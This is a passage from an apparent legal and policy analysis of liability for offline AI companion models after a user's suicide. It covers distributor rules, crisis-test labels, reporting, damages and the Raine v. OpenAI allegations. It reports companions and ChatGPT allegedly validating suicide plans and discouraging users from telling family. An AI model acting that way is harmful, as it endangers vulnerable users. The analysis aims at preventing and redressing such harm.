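A model hub such as Hugging Face stores the weights and can see who uploaded a file, how they described it, how often it is downloaded and what users report about it. A download tool such as Ollama fetches a model and runs it on the user's computer. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* says the company has no access to users' prompts or responses when the tool runs on their own device. An app store that sells an offline companion can inspect the app, and it knows the developer's identity and sometimes the buyer's age. A character-sharing site holds short descriptions that a moderator can read in a minute or two, whereas nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights.

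| Distributor | What it controls before the download | What it controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Listing, labels and search ranking | Nothing on the user's disk |
| Download tool | Which models it suggests, and any warning | Its own updates, and notices when the computer is online |
| App store | Review, age rating and listing | Delivery of the app's updates |
| Character-sharing site | Listing, labels and search ranking | Nothing on the user's disk |

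Model hubs, app stores and other distributors cannot see that Martin is in crisis, so any duty they owe has to concern what they offer and what they tell people about it.

### Their current rules

Hugging Face's best-documented check protects the user's computer. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says that a partner company scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results before they download. The hub also restricts material that "glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, which might cover a companion built to romanticise suicide. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, but that duty doesn't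 extend to suicide.

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to be at least 18 and forbid them to "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content". The terms don't mention self-harm or companions, and they make users "solely responsible for reviewing and verifying outputs before use". That may be fair to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but nobody can expect Martin to check his companion's replies while he is suicidal.

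GitHub, which hosts the code of many chat programs, has a more explicit rule. Its policy *Threats of Violence and Gratuitously Violent Content* forbids "encouraging another individual to engage in self harm", though it is unclear whether this covers a program whose character might do so. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) shows that GitHub told the Australian regulator it isn't a platform for distributing models, partly because it blocks files larger than about 100 megabytes. That limit rules out a 4-gigabyte model, but not a character card or a chat program's code.

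Apple and Google review apps before listing them and give each one an age rating. Apple can reject an app that risks physical harm. Google bans apps that promote suicide and requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. But a reviewer who tests an offline companion briefly won't see how it behaves after months of use.

Character-sharing sites range from businesses to hobby projects and have no common standard. *Developing and implementing self-harm and suicide content policies*, guidance from the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, says that sites hosting users' content need a clear policy on self-harm and suicide. A character site's policy should cover the characters as well as the comments. It could ban character cards that tell the character to encourage suicide while still allowing characters who have survived a crisis.

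### Labels, warnings and search

A hub could show a model's crisis-test results next to its size and licence. Someone choosing between two romantic fine-tunes could then see if one failed four times as often as the other. Uploaders could supply the results, but some would leave out bad ones, so the hub should test the most popular role-play models itself. At three cents per reply (an invented price), a test of 100 seven-turn conversations would cost $21 per model, or $10,500 for the top 500. Hugging Face passed two million models in 2025, so testing them all would cost more than $42 million, and most of them have nothing to do with companionship.

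Distributors should label a model that has no crisis test results "not tested for crises", because people may assume that a blank space means it passed. A compressed copy of a model needs its own test result and shouldn't display the original model's result.

If every model carries the same risk warning at download, people will click past it as they do with cookie notices. The hub could instead show the warning only for models that failed the test or whose makers removed refusals. A download tool could repeat it when the model first runs. Both warnings would be useful mainly for steering people towards a better model at the start.

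Age ratings wouldn't help Martin, but an app store can stop a child from installing a romantic companion. Adam's Law relies partly on age signals from app stores. Hugging Face has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* describes as a gate for models unsuitable for general audiences. That gate won't keep out a determined 14-year-old if passing it takes only a click.

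Search and recommendation may matter more than any label, since many people choose from the first page of results. A hub could leave failing models out of its trending lists while still letting people find them by name. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* describes directing people who search for suicide-related content to local support organisations, and character sites could do the same. If someone searches for a character who will understand wanting to die, the site is the only party in the supply chain that will know.

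### Reports and removal

Reporting a model on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets other users confirm the problem, but a suicidal user or a bereaved relative shouldn't have to describe a private conversation in public. A hub also needs a private form with crisis lines at the top. The form should have fields for the exact model file, the character's instructions and the settings, and a note that sharing the conversation is optional.

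A report about a model is easier to check than most complaints about a product, because the hub has the file and can run it. But one good conversation doesn't show that the model is safe. If it responds badly in one crisis conversation out of ten, a moderator needs 29 test conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

Once a moderator confirms a serious fault, the hub should label the model immediately, take it out of recommendations and tell the uploader what to fix. The hub should remove the model if someone built it to encourage suicide, or if the model encourages suicide in ordinary companion use and the uploader won't correct it.

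### Copies that people already have

No hub can recall a file from someone's disk, but a download tool could notify people that a corrected version exists, and it could do this without identifying which models they have.

The hub would publish a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, for every model it had withdrawn or corrected. Identical files have identical hashes. Whenever the tool went online, it would fetch the whole list and compare it with the hashes of the user's files on the user's own computer. If it found a match, it would explain the fault and offer the new version. A list of 1,000 hashes takes up about 32 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

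This would miss a copy that someone had compressed again, because any change to a file produces a new hash. Martin would see the notice only after reconnecting his computer. A user attached to a character may also refuse an update for fear of losing its voice, so the notice should say exactly what has changed.

### When a marketplace counts as a seller

Under American product liability law, a business that sells a defective product can be liable even if it never opened the box. In California, *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) extended this rule to an online marketplace. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery from another company on Amazon, and it exploded and burned her badly. Amazon argued that it had only provided the website, but the California Court of Appeal held that it could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken her payment, shipped the battery in its own packaging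 and controlled the other company's contact with her. Other states disagree, including Texas, where the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Amazon wasn't the seller of goods it had never owned.

An app store that charges for an offline companion is in much the same position as Amazon was in *Bolger*. It reviews the app, takes the payment, keeps a commission and delivers the download. A hub also stores and delivers files, but Martin paid nothing for his, and strict liability generally requires a commercial seller. His family could argue that the hub gives away files to attract paying business customers. That argument seems weak, though it is more plausible against a company than against the volunteers. Like the supplier of a component, the hub could also argue that Martin got the finished companion elsewhere.

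### Scott v. Amazon

The closest comparison for a distributor may be the lawsuits over a chemical that people bought on Amazon and used to end their lives. Halverson (2026), in the *Seattle Times*, counted at least ten suits since 2022, involving 28 families. The Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) concerned four of the people who died, aged 17 to 27.

Their families alleged that Amazon kept selling the chemical without checking buyers' ages, even though bereaved parents had been telling the company about such deaths since 2018 and Congress had written to it. They also alleged that Amazon recommended other products that could assist a suicide and deleted reviews in which grieving relatives warned other customers.

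An appeals court had ruled for Amazon because it regarded suicide as a superseding cause. The supreme court unanimously reversed that decision on 19 February. It held that a seller must take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of its sales, and that a jury should decide whether these deaths were foreseeable. Amazon had objected that retailers had no principle for judging how much misuse triggers a duty to stop selling. The court answered that Amazon was overstating the ruling, which only let the suits continue. Justice González wrote separately that he saw no difference between recommending the products together online and putting them on the same shelf.

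The Ninth Circuit then revived similar claims by two more families in March, in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). It read Washington law as allowing a claim against a careless seller even if the product wasn't defective. Both courts assumed that the families' allegations were true. The suits have returned to the trial courts, and no jury appears to have decided one as of early December.

*Scott* is useful to Martin's family because the families in that case rely largely on Amazon's knowledge of how some customers were using a product. In the therapist cases, the defendant had to know about a particular dangerous or suicidal person. A hub can't know about Martin, but it could learn from several reports that a particular model goes along with users' suicide plans. Amazon's question about how much misuse is enough is easier to answer for a hub, because one report that a moderator can reproduce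 shows the fault.

*Scott* differs from Martin's case in important ways. The families say the chemical has no household use, while most people who download a role-play model enjoy it as entertainment, so withdrawing the model would take more away from legitimate users. Amazon also made money from each sale. A model harms people through words, which raises free-speech defences that a chemical doesn't. If nobody had reported Martin's model, his family would have little evidence that the hub knew about the danger, and *Scott* would probably not help them much.

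### Section 230 and model weights

Section 230 bars claims that treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. No court appears to have ruled on whether a model's weights count as such information. A hub would argue that the fine-tuner made and uploaded the file, and that the statute doesn't limit "information" to things people can read. In 2021 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected Google from claims over other companies' apps in its store. Martin's family would reply that their complaint is about the file's behaviour, and that nobody had written the harmful reply when he downloaded it. The hub probably has the better argument if all it did was store the file.

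Whether Section 230 bars a family's claim depends largely on what the family says the hub should have done. The statute most clearly protects editorial decisions, such as whether to remove a model, so a claim that the hub should have warned people has a better chance. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit allowed a failure-to-warn claim against a networking site that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims, although courts have since read that decision narrowly. Similarly, in the Amazon suits, the claims about sales and missing warnings are going ahead, but the trial judge in *McCarthy* held that Section 230 barred the claim about deleted reviews, and the families didn't appeal that point.

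The law on recommendations is less settled. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect, but other courts have taken the opposite view. A hub's trending list could raise the same dispute. App stores that take payment are also more exposed to lawsuits, because in 2025 a federal judge let claims go ahead against Apple and Google for processing payments in casino-style apps.

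A hub that labels a model "safe in a crisis" could be liable if the label is wrong, because the words are its own. Staying silent preserves its Section 230 protection, which gives hubs a reason not to label models at all. A hub can reduce the risk by publishing the test result, the date and the name of whoever ran the test, without adding a verdict. This is also more honest, because no existing test can show that a companion is safe. Section 230 separately protects good-faith removal of material that a site considers objectionable, so an American hub faces little legal risk in taking down a dangerous model.

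### European and Australian rules for hosts

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. Anyone can notify the host of where the content is and why it is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. The host doesn't have to search everything it stores, but it must normally give the uploader reasons for removing something.

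If Martin lived in Germany, his family would have difficulty showing that the model was illegal. A model built to encourage suicide may break the criminal law of some member states, but a hobbyist's fine-tune that merely answers a crisis badly probably breaks no law, so a notice about it might not oblige the hub to act. The hub could still remove the model under its own terms.

Australia has written rules specifically for model hubs. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) covers self-harm material and defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that makes models available and lets users upload them. These platforms must tell their customers to obey Australian content laws, take proportionate action against those who don't, and give the public a way to contact them about breaches. They don't have to assess risks or test anything. The code also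 excludes material that a model generates outside the platform, so it would not cover Martin's conversation. The code is one of a set that took effect in March 2026, which eSafety (2026) says are meant to protect children.

### Should hubs be the control point?

The best argument for relying on hubs is that it has already worked for another kind of harm. eSafety calls hosting platforms "gatekeepers" and compares them to app stores. After the regulator warned Hugging Face in 2025 that Australians were using some of its models to make child sexual exploitation material, the company changed its terms for every account holder. It must now enforce those terms, and a platform that breaks the Australian rules risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A single regulator therefore affected uploaders worldwide, including anonymous ones it could never have traced. Hugging Face has also accepted some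 responsibility, writing in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that hosts may amplify harm.

That case was easier than Martin's because almost everyone agrees that child sexual exploitation material should be illegal, while people disagree about how a fictional character should talk about death. If one hub dominates, its staff would in effect decide this for novelists, for people who use a companion to talk about grief, and for speakers of languages that no moderator reads. A hub that could be fined for leaving a model up, but not for taking one down, would probably remove too many models.

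Removal can also push people to other sites. After Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people in 2025, the news site 404 Media found that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Someone who finds the same companion elsewhere gets the same replies but may lose the label and any notice of a correction. Others may end up with something worse. Suppose that the removed model gives a bad reply in 20 per cent of crises, the models left on the hub in 5 per cent, and the models on an unmoderated site in 40 per cent. Removal then does more harm than good if the share of users who leave for the unmoderated site, m, satisfies

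m > (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05)

which is about 43 per cent. All these figures are invented. But if the removed model were as bad as those on the unmoderated site, removal would still help even if nearly everyone left. This is a good reason to label mediocre models and remove only the worst.

Hubs are well placed to inform people and correct mistakes, but not to decide which companions may exist. A large hub has the resources to test popular models and answer private reports. A hobbyist running a small character site can reasonably do less, but can still write a clear rule and read the reports.

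### A checklist for distributors

| Task | Who does it | What a careful distributor would do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | All four | Ban models and characters built to encourage suicide, but allow fiction and recovery | The rule covers comments but not models or characters |
| Label | Hub and download tool | Show the crisis-test result, its date and the tester, or say there was no test | A compressed copy shows the original's result |
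| Warn at download | Hub and download tool | Warn about models that failed or had their refusals removed | Every model has the same warning |
| Restrict by age | App store, and hubs where they can | Rate romantic companions for adults and pass on the age signal | A click counts as proof of age |
| Set safer defaults | All four | Recommend tested models, and show crisis services to people who search for suicide | A trending list promotes a model with a confirmed fault |
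| Take reports | All four | Offer a private form and try to reproduce the fault | A bereaved relative has to post in public |
| Remove | Hub, app store and character site | Remove the worst models, give reasons and hear appeals | Moderators delete dark fiction, or ignore a confirmed report |
| Pass on corrections | Download tool and app store | Compare hashes on the user's device and explain the fix | The tool sends the company a list of the user's models |

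## Working out who fell short after a death

Suppose nobody reached Martin in time, and he died. His sister finds the companion still on his computer and wants to know whether the people who made it share the blame. Before deciding who pays, a court would have to establish what was running that night, who had changed it, which safeguard was missing and whether that safeguard would have kept him alive. If Martin lived in California, where most of the chatbot suits are, his sister could bring a wrongful death claim only if he left no closer heir, such as a child or a parent, and she would normally have two years to file. The 988 line also takes calls from people who have lost someone to suicide.

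### Preserving the computer

When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company had his conversations on its servers. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). Martin's sister has the only copy of Martin's conversations. The makers of the companion would have to ask her for it, and a judge could penalise her claim if she wiped the disk or deleted the parts that didn't help her.

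She should leave the computer switched off, because opening the program could overwrite the conversation or install an update. A forensic examiner can copy the whole disk without changing it. If the police or the coroner took the computer, she can ask them for a full copy of the disk. If Martin encrypted the disk and nobody has the password, there may be no case.

The copy needs to include the saved conversation, model file and character card, along with the program's version and settings. The examiner can compute the model file's hash and compare it with the hub's listing. A match identifies the exact upload, even if Martin renamed the file. If no listing matches, somebody changed the file after the download, or the uploader replaced the one on the hub.

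A lawyer should also write to the hub within days, since websites often delete account records on a schedule. The letter would ask the hub to keep every version of the model, the download page as Martin saw it, any reports about the model, and any records that identify the uploader. Meanwhile, the family can sue the fine-tuner under a placeholder name. Adam Raine's parents did this in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which lists ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. A judge can order the hub to reveal who the fine-tuner is, but may first want some evidence that the claim is sound.

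A complete log can contain patterns that aren't visible in any single reply. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), Charbel Habib told KQED that two particular words appeared 32 times in three of his son Mathias's ChatGPT sessions. A relative can leave the reading to a lawyer or an expert, and a judge can keep most of the log out of the public record.

A local log is also easier to challenge than a company's. Many chat programs let users edit either side of the conversation or regenerate replies until they like one. The makers would ask whether Martin did this, and old backups and file dates may show whether he did. If a detector keeps no log, which is better for privacy, the family and the volunteers have no proof of whether it ever triggered.

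### Replaying the last conversation

The family needs to know how often the companion would give a reply like the one Martin received. An expert can measure this by giving it the saved conversation up to his last message and collecting a few hundred replies. This works even if, as the makers may object, nobody can reproduce the original reply. A language model picks each word partly at random, and even with the same random seed, a different graphics card or software version can change the result.

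The expert can then swap one part at a time. The invented figures below show the share of 200 replays in which the model treated Martin's plan as part of the story.

| Model | Without the character card | With the character card |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, before compression | 22% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned, 4-bit file | 25% | 60% |

On these results, the fine-tuning caused most of the failures and the character added more. Compression may have had no effect, because a difference of 5 points could easily be chance with 200 replays. The base model's developer would cite the top row to argue that its part was sound. The family would reply that 6 per cent is far too high a failure rate for answers to a suicide plan, and would ask whether the developer knew that a little role-play training could raise it tenfold.

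Replays can't settle everything, because they start from a conversation that the fine-tuned model had already shaped for five months. The original model might have persuaded Martin to ring his sister in the second month, and no replay of the last evening could show that. A court could appoint a neutral expert to run the replays, which would at least stop each side from choosing its own settings.

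### Would the missing safeguard have helped?

The family has to show that Martin would probably have lived if the makers had taken care. In statistical terms, let r₁ be the risk of death without a safeguard and r₀ the risk with it. If the safeguard never causes a death, the chance that it would have saved someone who died without it is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The chance that a missing safeguard would have prevented the death exceeds one half only if the safeguard cuts the risk by more than half. In the veterans' hospital figures, the risk was 5.3 per cent without safety plans and follow-up calls and 3.0 per cent with them, which at face value is a 43 per cent reduction. So even one of the best-supported measures falls short, and a stored helpline number would do much worse. California courts generally don't compensate people for losing a chance of survival that was below one half.

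The family will probably lose on causation if its whole complaint is that the program lacked a helpline. It has a better case if the companion did something harmful, because then the jury can look at what happened to Martin in particular. If he typed that he was thinking of ringing his sister and the character asked him to stay with it instead, that exchange would be more persuasive than any average from a clinical study. The log could also defeat the claim, for example if the character had urged him to ring her and he had refused.

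### Suicide as a superseding cause

Even if a family proves all this, a court may apply the older rule that suicide is the person's own act and breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In 1881 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold a railway liable for the suicide of a passenger who had lost his sanity after a collision eight months earlier. The law firm Tyson & Mendes expects OpenAI to rely on this rule in *Raine*, perhaps by citing cases in which courts declined to blame a book for a reader's death.

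Courts have long made exceptions to the rule. Hospitals and jails can't rely on it when they had a duty to prevent the suicide. Another exception applies when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to control the impulse to die by suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable in that situation, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. The court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious distress, holding that they can be liable if their conduct was a substantial factor in the death.

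Martin's family would struggle to meet the *Tate* test. He had a plan and had chosen a day, which the makers would present as evidence of control. Many clinicians would disagree, since a severely depressed person can plan carefully and still be unable to see any other option. But the family would need an expert to say this was true of Martin without ever having met him.

Under the modern approach, which suits the family better, the test is whether suicide was one of the dangers that made the conduct careless. A companion's crisis replies should be tested because a user may die, so a user's death would be an odd reason to excuse a maker who skipped the testing. In *Scott v. Amazon*, the court left foreseeability to a jury on similar reasoning, and *Garcia* survived a motion to dismiss before it settled. Criminal courts have moved in the same direction. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court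 upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, by phone, to go through with suicide after he hesitated. Adam's parents make a comparable argument from California's law against deliberately aiding a suicide, but a company that trained a model carelessly lacks the intent that crime requires.

A judge today would probably let a jury decide a case in which the companion encouraged the user, but a case in which it said nothing or replied clumsily could still fail before it reached a jury.

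### Both sides of Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, validated his plans and discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in. They also say, as Tyson & Mendes report, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

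Much of the complaint is about two changes to OpenAI's instructions. In May 2024, five days before it launched the model Adam used, the company allegedly stopped telling its models to refuse conversations about suicide and instead told them to let users feel heard and never end the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's parents say his use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

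OpenAI answered that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reports the company's claims that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, that it had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had said people ignored his cries for help. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It said its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

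The misuse argument looks weak. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that writes instructions for conversations about suicide has foreseen them. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a better argument, because they make it harder to prove that he would otherwise have lived. But they also help his parents show foreseeability, since crisis safeguards exist for people who are already vulnerable.

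The 100 referrals matter less than what came after them, because a chatbot undoes its advice to call a helpline if it then goes back to discussing the plan. The parents' argument about the 2024 change also has a weakness, since clinicians often want a helper to stay in the conversation. A jury may therefore think that OpenAI was right to drop the flat refusal and wrong only in how the model behaved afterwards.

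The Raines opposed joining their case to the others, according to the California Superior Court's coordination order. They now share a judge, Ethan Schulman, with many other families. Lawyers told him in July that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Disputes over what else may have caused the harm will probably take up much of that time. In the related suits against social media companies, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360, *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

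Some of these arguments would change a great deal in a suit over Martin's death.

| Argument | Who makes it | With an offline companion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or systems saw the danger and did nothing | Family | Disappears, because no company had the messages |
| The maker weakened its own safeguard | Family | Moves to the fine-tuner, and to a developer that knew how easily the safeguard would fail |
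| He was at risk before he used it | Makers | About as strong |
| It sent him to help many times | Makers | Weaker, unless the saved conversation shows it |
| He broke the terms of use | Makers | Weaker, because confiding is what a companion is for |
| Somebody else changed the product | Makers | Much stronger for the base developer and the hub |
| He controlled the safeguards himself | Makers | Stronger, though only if he changed them |

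### Dividing the loss

Suppose the family wins, and the jury puts the economic loss (such as lost financial support and funeral costs) at $1 million and the non-economic loss (such as the loss of Martin's company and affection) at $10 million. It assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the base developer, 50 per cent to the fine-tuner, 10 per cent to the distributor and 20 per cent to Martin. Nobody can find the fine-tuner. These figures are invented, and a sister who didn't depend on Martin's income would probably receive much less, but the method would be the same. Assigning Martin a share of the fault is a legal device for reducing damages, and it doesn't mean he deserved what happened.

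Martin's 20 per cent comes off everything, which leaves $8.8 million. California then treats the two kinds of loss differently. The developer and the distributor are each liable for all of the remaining $800,000 of economic loss, so the family can collect it from either. For non-economic loss, section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, which voters added in 1986 through Proposition 51, makes each defendant liable only "in direct proportion to that defendant's percentage of fault". The family collects

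(1 − d) × E + s × N

where E is the economic loss, N the non-economic loss, d the share of the person who died, and s the combined share of the defendants who can pay. That is 0.8 × $1 million + 0.3 × $10 million, or $3.8 million.

| | Share of fault | Loss divided by share | Supply chain jointly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss, after Martin's share | | $0.8 million, from either solvent defendant | $0.8 million |
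| Non-economic loss: developer | 20% | $2 million | Up to $8 million |
| Non-economic loss: distributor | 10% | $1 million | Up to $8 million |
| Non-economic loss: fine-tuner | 50% | Owes $5 million, pays nothing | The solvent members cover it |
| Family collects | | $3.8 million | $8.8 million |

The missing $5 million is the untraceable fine-tuner's share. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that other defendants don't have to cover the share of non-economic damages attributed to an employer who is immune from suit, and the same reasoning applies to someone nobody can find. Every percentage point of fault the developer's lawyers shift to the fine-tuner costs the family $100,000. The family would also lose any share the jury assigned to the volunteers, whom this calculation leaves out.

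The amounts in the second column come from strict product liability. The fork assembly Shawn Wimberly bought for his mountain bike broke because its maker in Taiwan had welded it badly. Derby, the distributor, wanted the jury to assign most of the fault to the maker. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), the California Court of Appeal refused to allow this and left Derby responsible for the whole award, though Derby could seek the money from others in the distribution chain. If the same rule covered Martin's companion, the family could demand all $8.8 million from any member of its distribution chain that was strictly liable and able to pay.

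In an earlier California Court of Appeal case, *Moreno v. S.H. Kress & Co.*, toy gun caps burned a three-year-old. Nobody knew who had made them and the distributor was bankrupt, so the shop had to pay all the damages. The ruling was later removed from official publication, so lawyers can't rely on it (Reed Smith, 1998). But *Wimberly* had already adopted its reasoning and is still good law.

One of the four difficulties Martin's family would have with *Wimberly* is that the court limited its rule to injuries "caused solely by a defective product", and a jury that gives Martin 20 per cent of the fault has arguably found another cause. The family can answer with *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which the California Supreme Court held that a dead man's carelessness reduces what his family can recover but leaves the manufacturer strictly liable for the rest. That seems the better reading,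 and it produces the $8.8 million.

The makers would also say that Martin assembled several products. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Product Liability Alert* explains that California courts hold everyone in the chain of distribution jointly liable for a single defective product, but divide liability for non-economic loss when several products contribute. The California Court of Appeal divided it in *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1998), an asbestos case based only on strict liability. Martin downloaded a program from one group and a model from another, so the setup looks more like two products than an app sold with its model inside would.

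An unpaid hobbyist who fine-tuned the model creates another difficulty, because they probably aren't part of the strictly liable chain and count as a separate negligent party, whose share of the damages the others needn't cover.

Joint liability mostly falls on businesses later in the supply chain. A seller is liable for a defective part that somebody else supplied, as Chase (2013) explains in *Looking for component part liability in defective products*, but the maker of a sound part isn't liable for what others later did to it. *Wimberly* would therefore help less against the base developer than against a business that sold the finished companion. The distributor could owe the full amount with only 10 per cent of the fault, if a court treated it as a seller. The California Court of Appeal treated Amazon as a seller in *Loomis v. Amazon*, over a hoverboard from another company, but that case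 involved a sale, and Martin got his file free from a hub.

On Martin's facts, $3.8 million is much more likely than $8.8 million, and either sum depends on the family proving carelessness and causation. The replays make that case hardest to prove against the developer, the only defendant with plenty of money.

### Four changes to the facts

If Martin had been 14, the family's case would be stronger on almost every point. California courts judge a child's care by what is reasonable for that age, so a jury might give him no share of the fault. If it divided his 20 per cent among the others in proportion to their own shares, the developer would have 25 per cent and the distributor 12.5, and the family would collect $4.75 million of $11 million. The argument that the death was a free and informed choice would also be much weaker. The makers' best reply would be that they sold or listed the companion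 for adults and took real steps to keep children out.

If a business had sold the companion as a therapist, the family could argue that preventing suicide was part of what it had promised, which brings the claim close to the exception for hospitals. A single commercial seller also makes joint liability more likely. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot in effect practised medicine without a licence by advising their daughter on her medication. Unlike those parents, a family suing over a suicide involving a therapy bot has to overcome the superseding-cause rule, though the "therapist" label makes that easier.

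Suppose instead that Martin had chosen a well-tested model and deleted its crisis protocol himself. His family would probably lose against everyone who had supplied the protocol. They might still have a claim if the makers had advertised how easily users could remove it, or if the model would have answered just as badly with it in place. A jury should assign Martin less fault if he switched off an annoying banner during a good month than if he decided to face a crisis without help. Even a large share of the fault wouldn't end the claim, because California reduces damages in proportion to that share.

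A developer is in the worst position if it had already heard about earlier deaths. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a maker is strictly liable for a missing warning only if it knew or could have known of the risk. A letter from a bereaved parent, with a log attached, largely establishes that knowledge in cases involving later users. The developer can't recall the files, but it can warn the hubs, publish a corrected model and stop recommending the old one. If it did nothing, a jury could find conscious disregard and add punitive damages. A report about a different model, or one with no detail that anyone could check, would be much weaker evidence. A defendant who intended the harm, such as someone who built a companion to encourage suicide, can't use Proposition 51 to limit what he owes.

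### When nobody can pay

A judgment against Martin's fine-tuner or the volunteers might be worth nothing. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *Caught Between a Rock and a Hard Law* explains that strict liability is usually justified on the grounds that businesses can spread the cost through prices and insurance. Volunteers who charge nothing can't spread it through prices. A companion company with 50,000 subscribers that expected one judgment of $8.8 million every ten years would need $880,000 a year, or about $1.50 a month from each subscriber, before the insurer's own costs.

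Compulsory insurance would therefore make sense for businesses that sell companions. Insurers could ask for crisis-test results before setting a premium, which would give businesses a reason to test before anyone came to harm. But insurers have little experience on which to base premiums for this risk, and some have moved to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. A hobbyist's home insurance might cover injuries they carelessly cause to others, though insurers would look for an exclusion there too. Requiring hobbyists to buy a policy before uploading a model would stop most of them, including the careful ones.

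State governments can sue without waiting for a family to do so. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Such suits can bring penalties and court-ordered changes to a product, which may protect future users, but the penalties generally go to the state rather than the family. The suits are also of little use against an anonymous uploader.

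A compensation fund could pay families when no defendant can. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988. A tax on each dose funds it, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A similar fund for companions could collect a levy from commercial developers, app stores and large hubs. Its administrators would still have to decide whether a companion contributed to a death, which is the hardest question in a lawsuit and would be no easier for them. Companies would also have less reason to be careful, unless the levy was lower for those with good test results.

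A smaller fund would avoid most of these problems. It could pay an independent examiner to copy the disk and replay the conversation, pay for counselling for the relatives, and report any confirmed fault to the hub and the developer. Even if Martin's sister never sued anyone, she would learn what the companion had told him, and others using the same file could get a warning.
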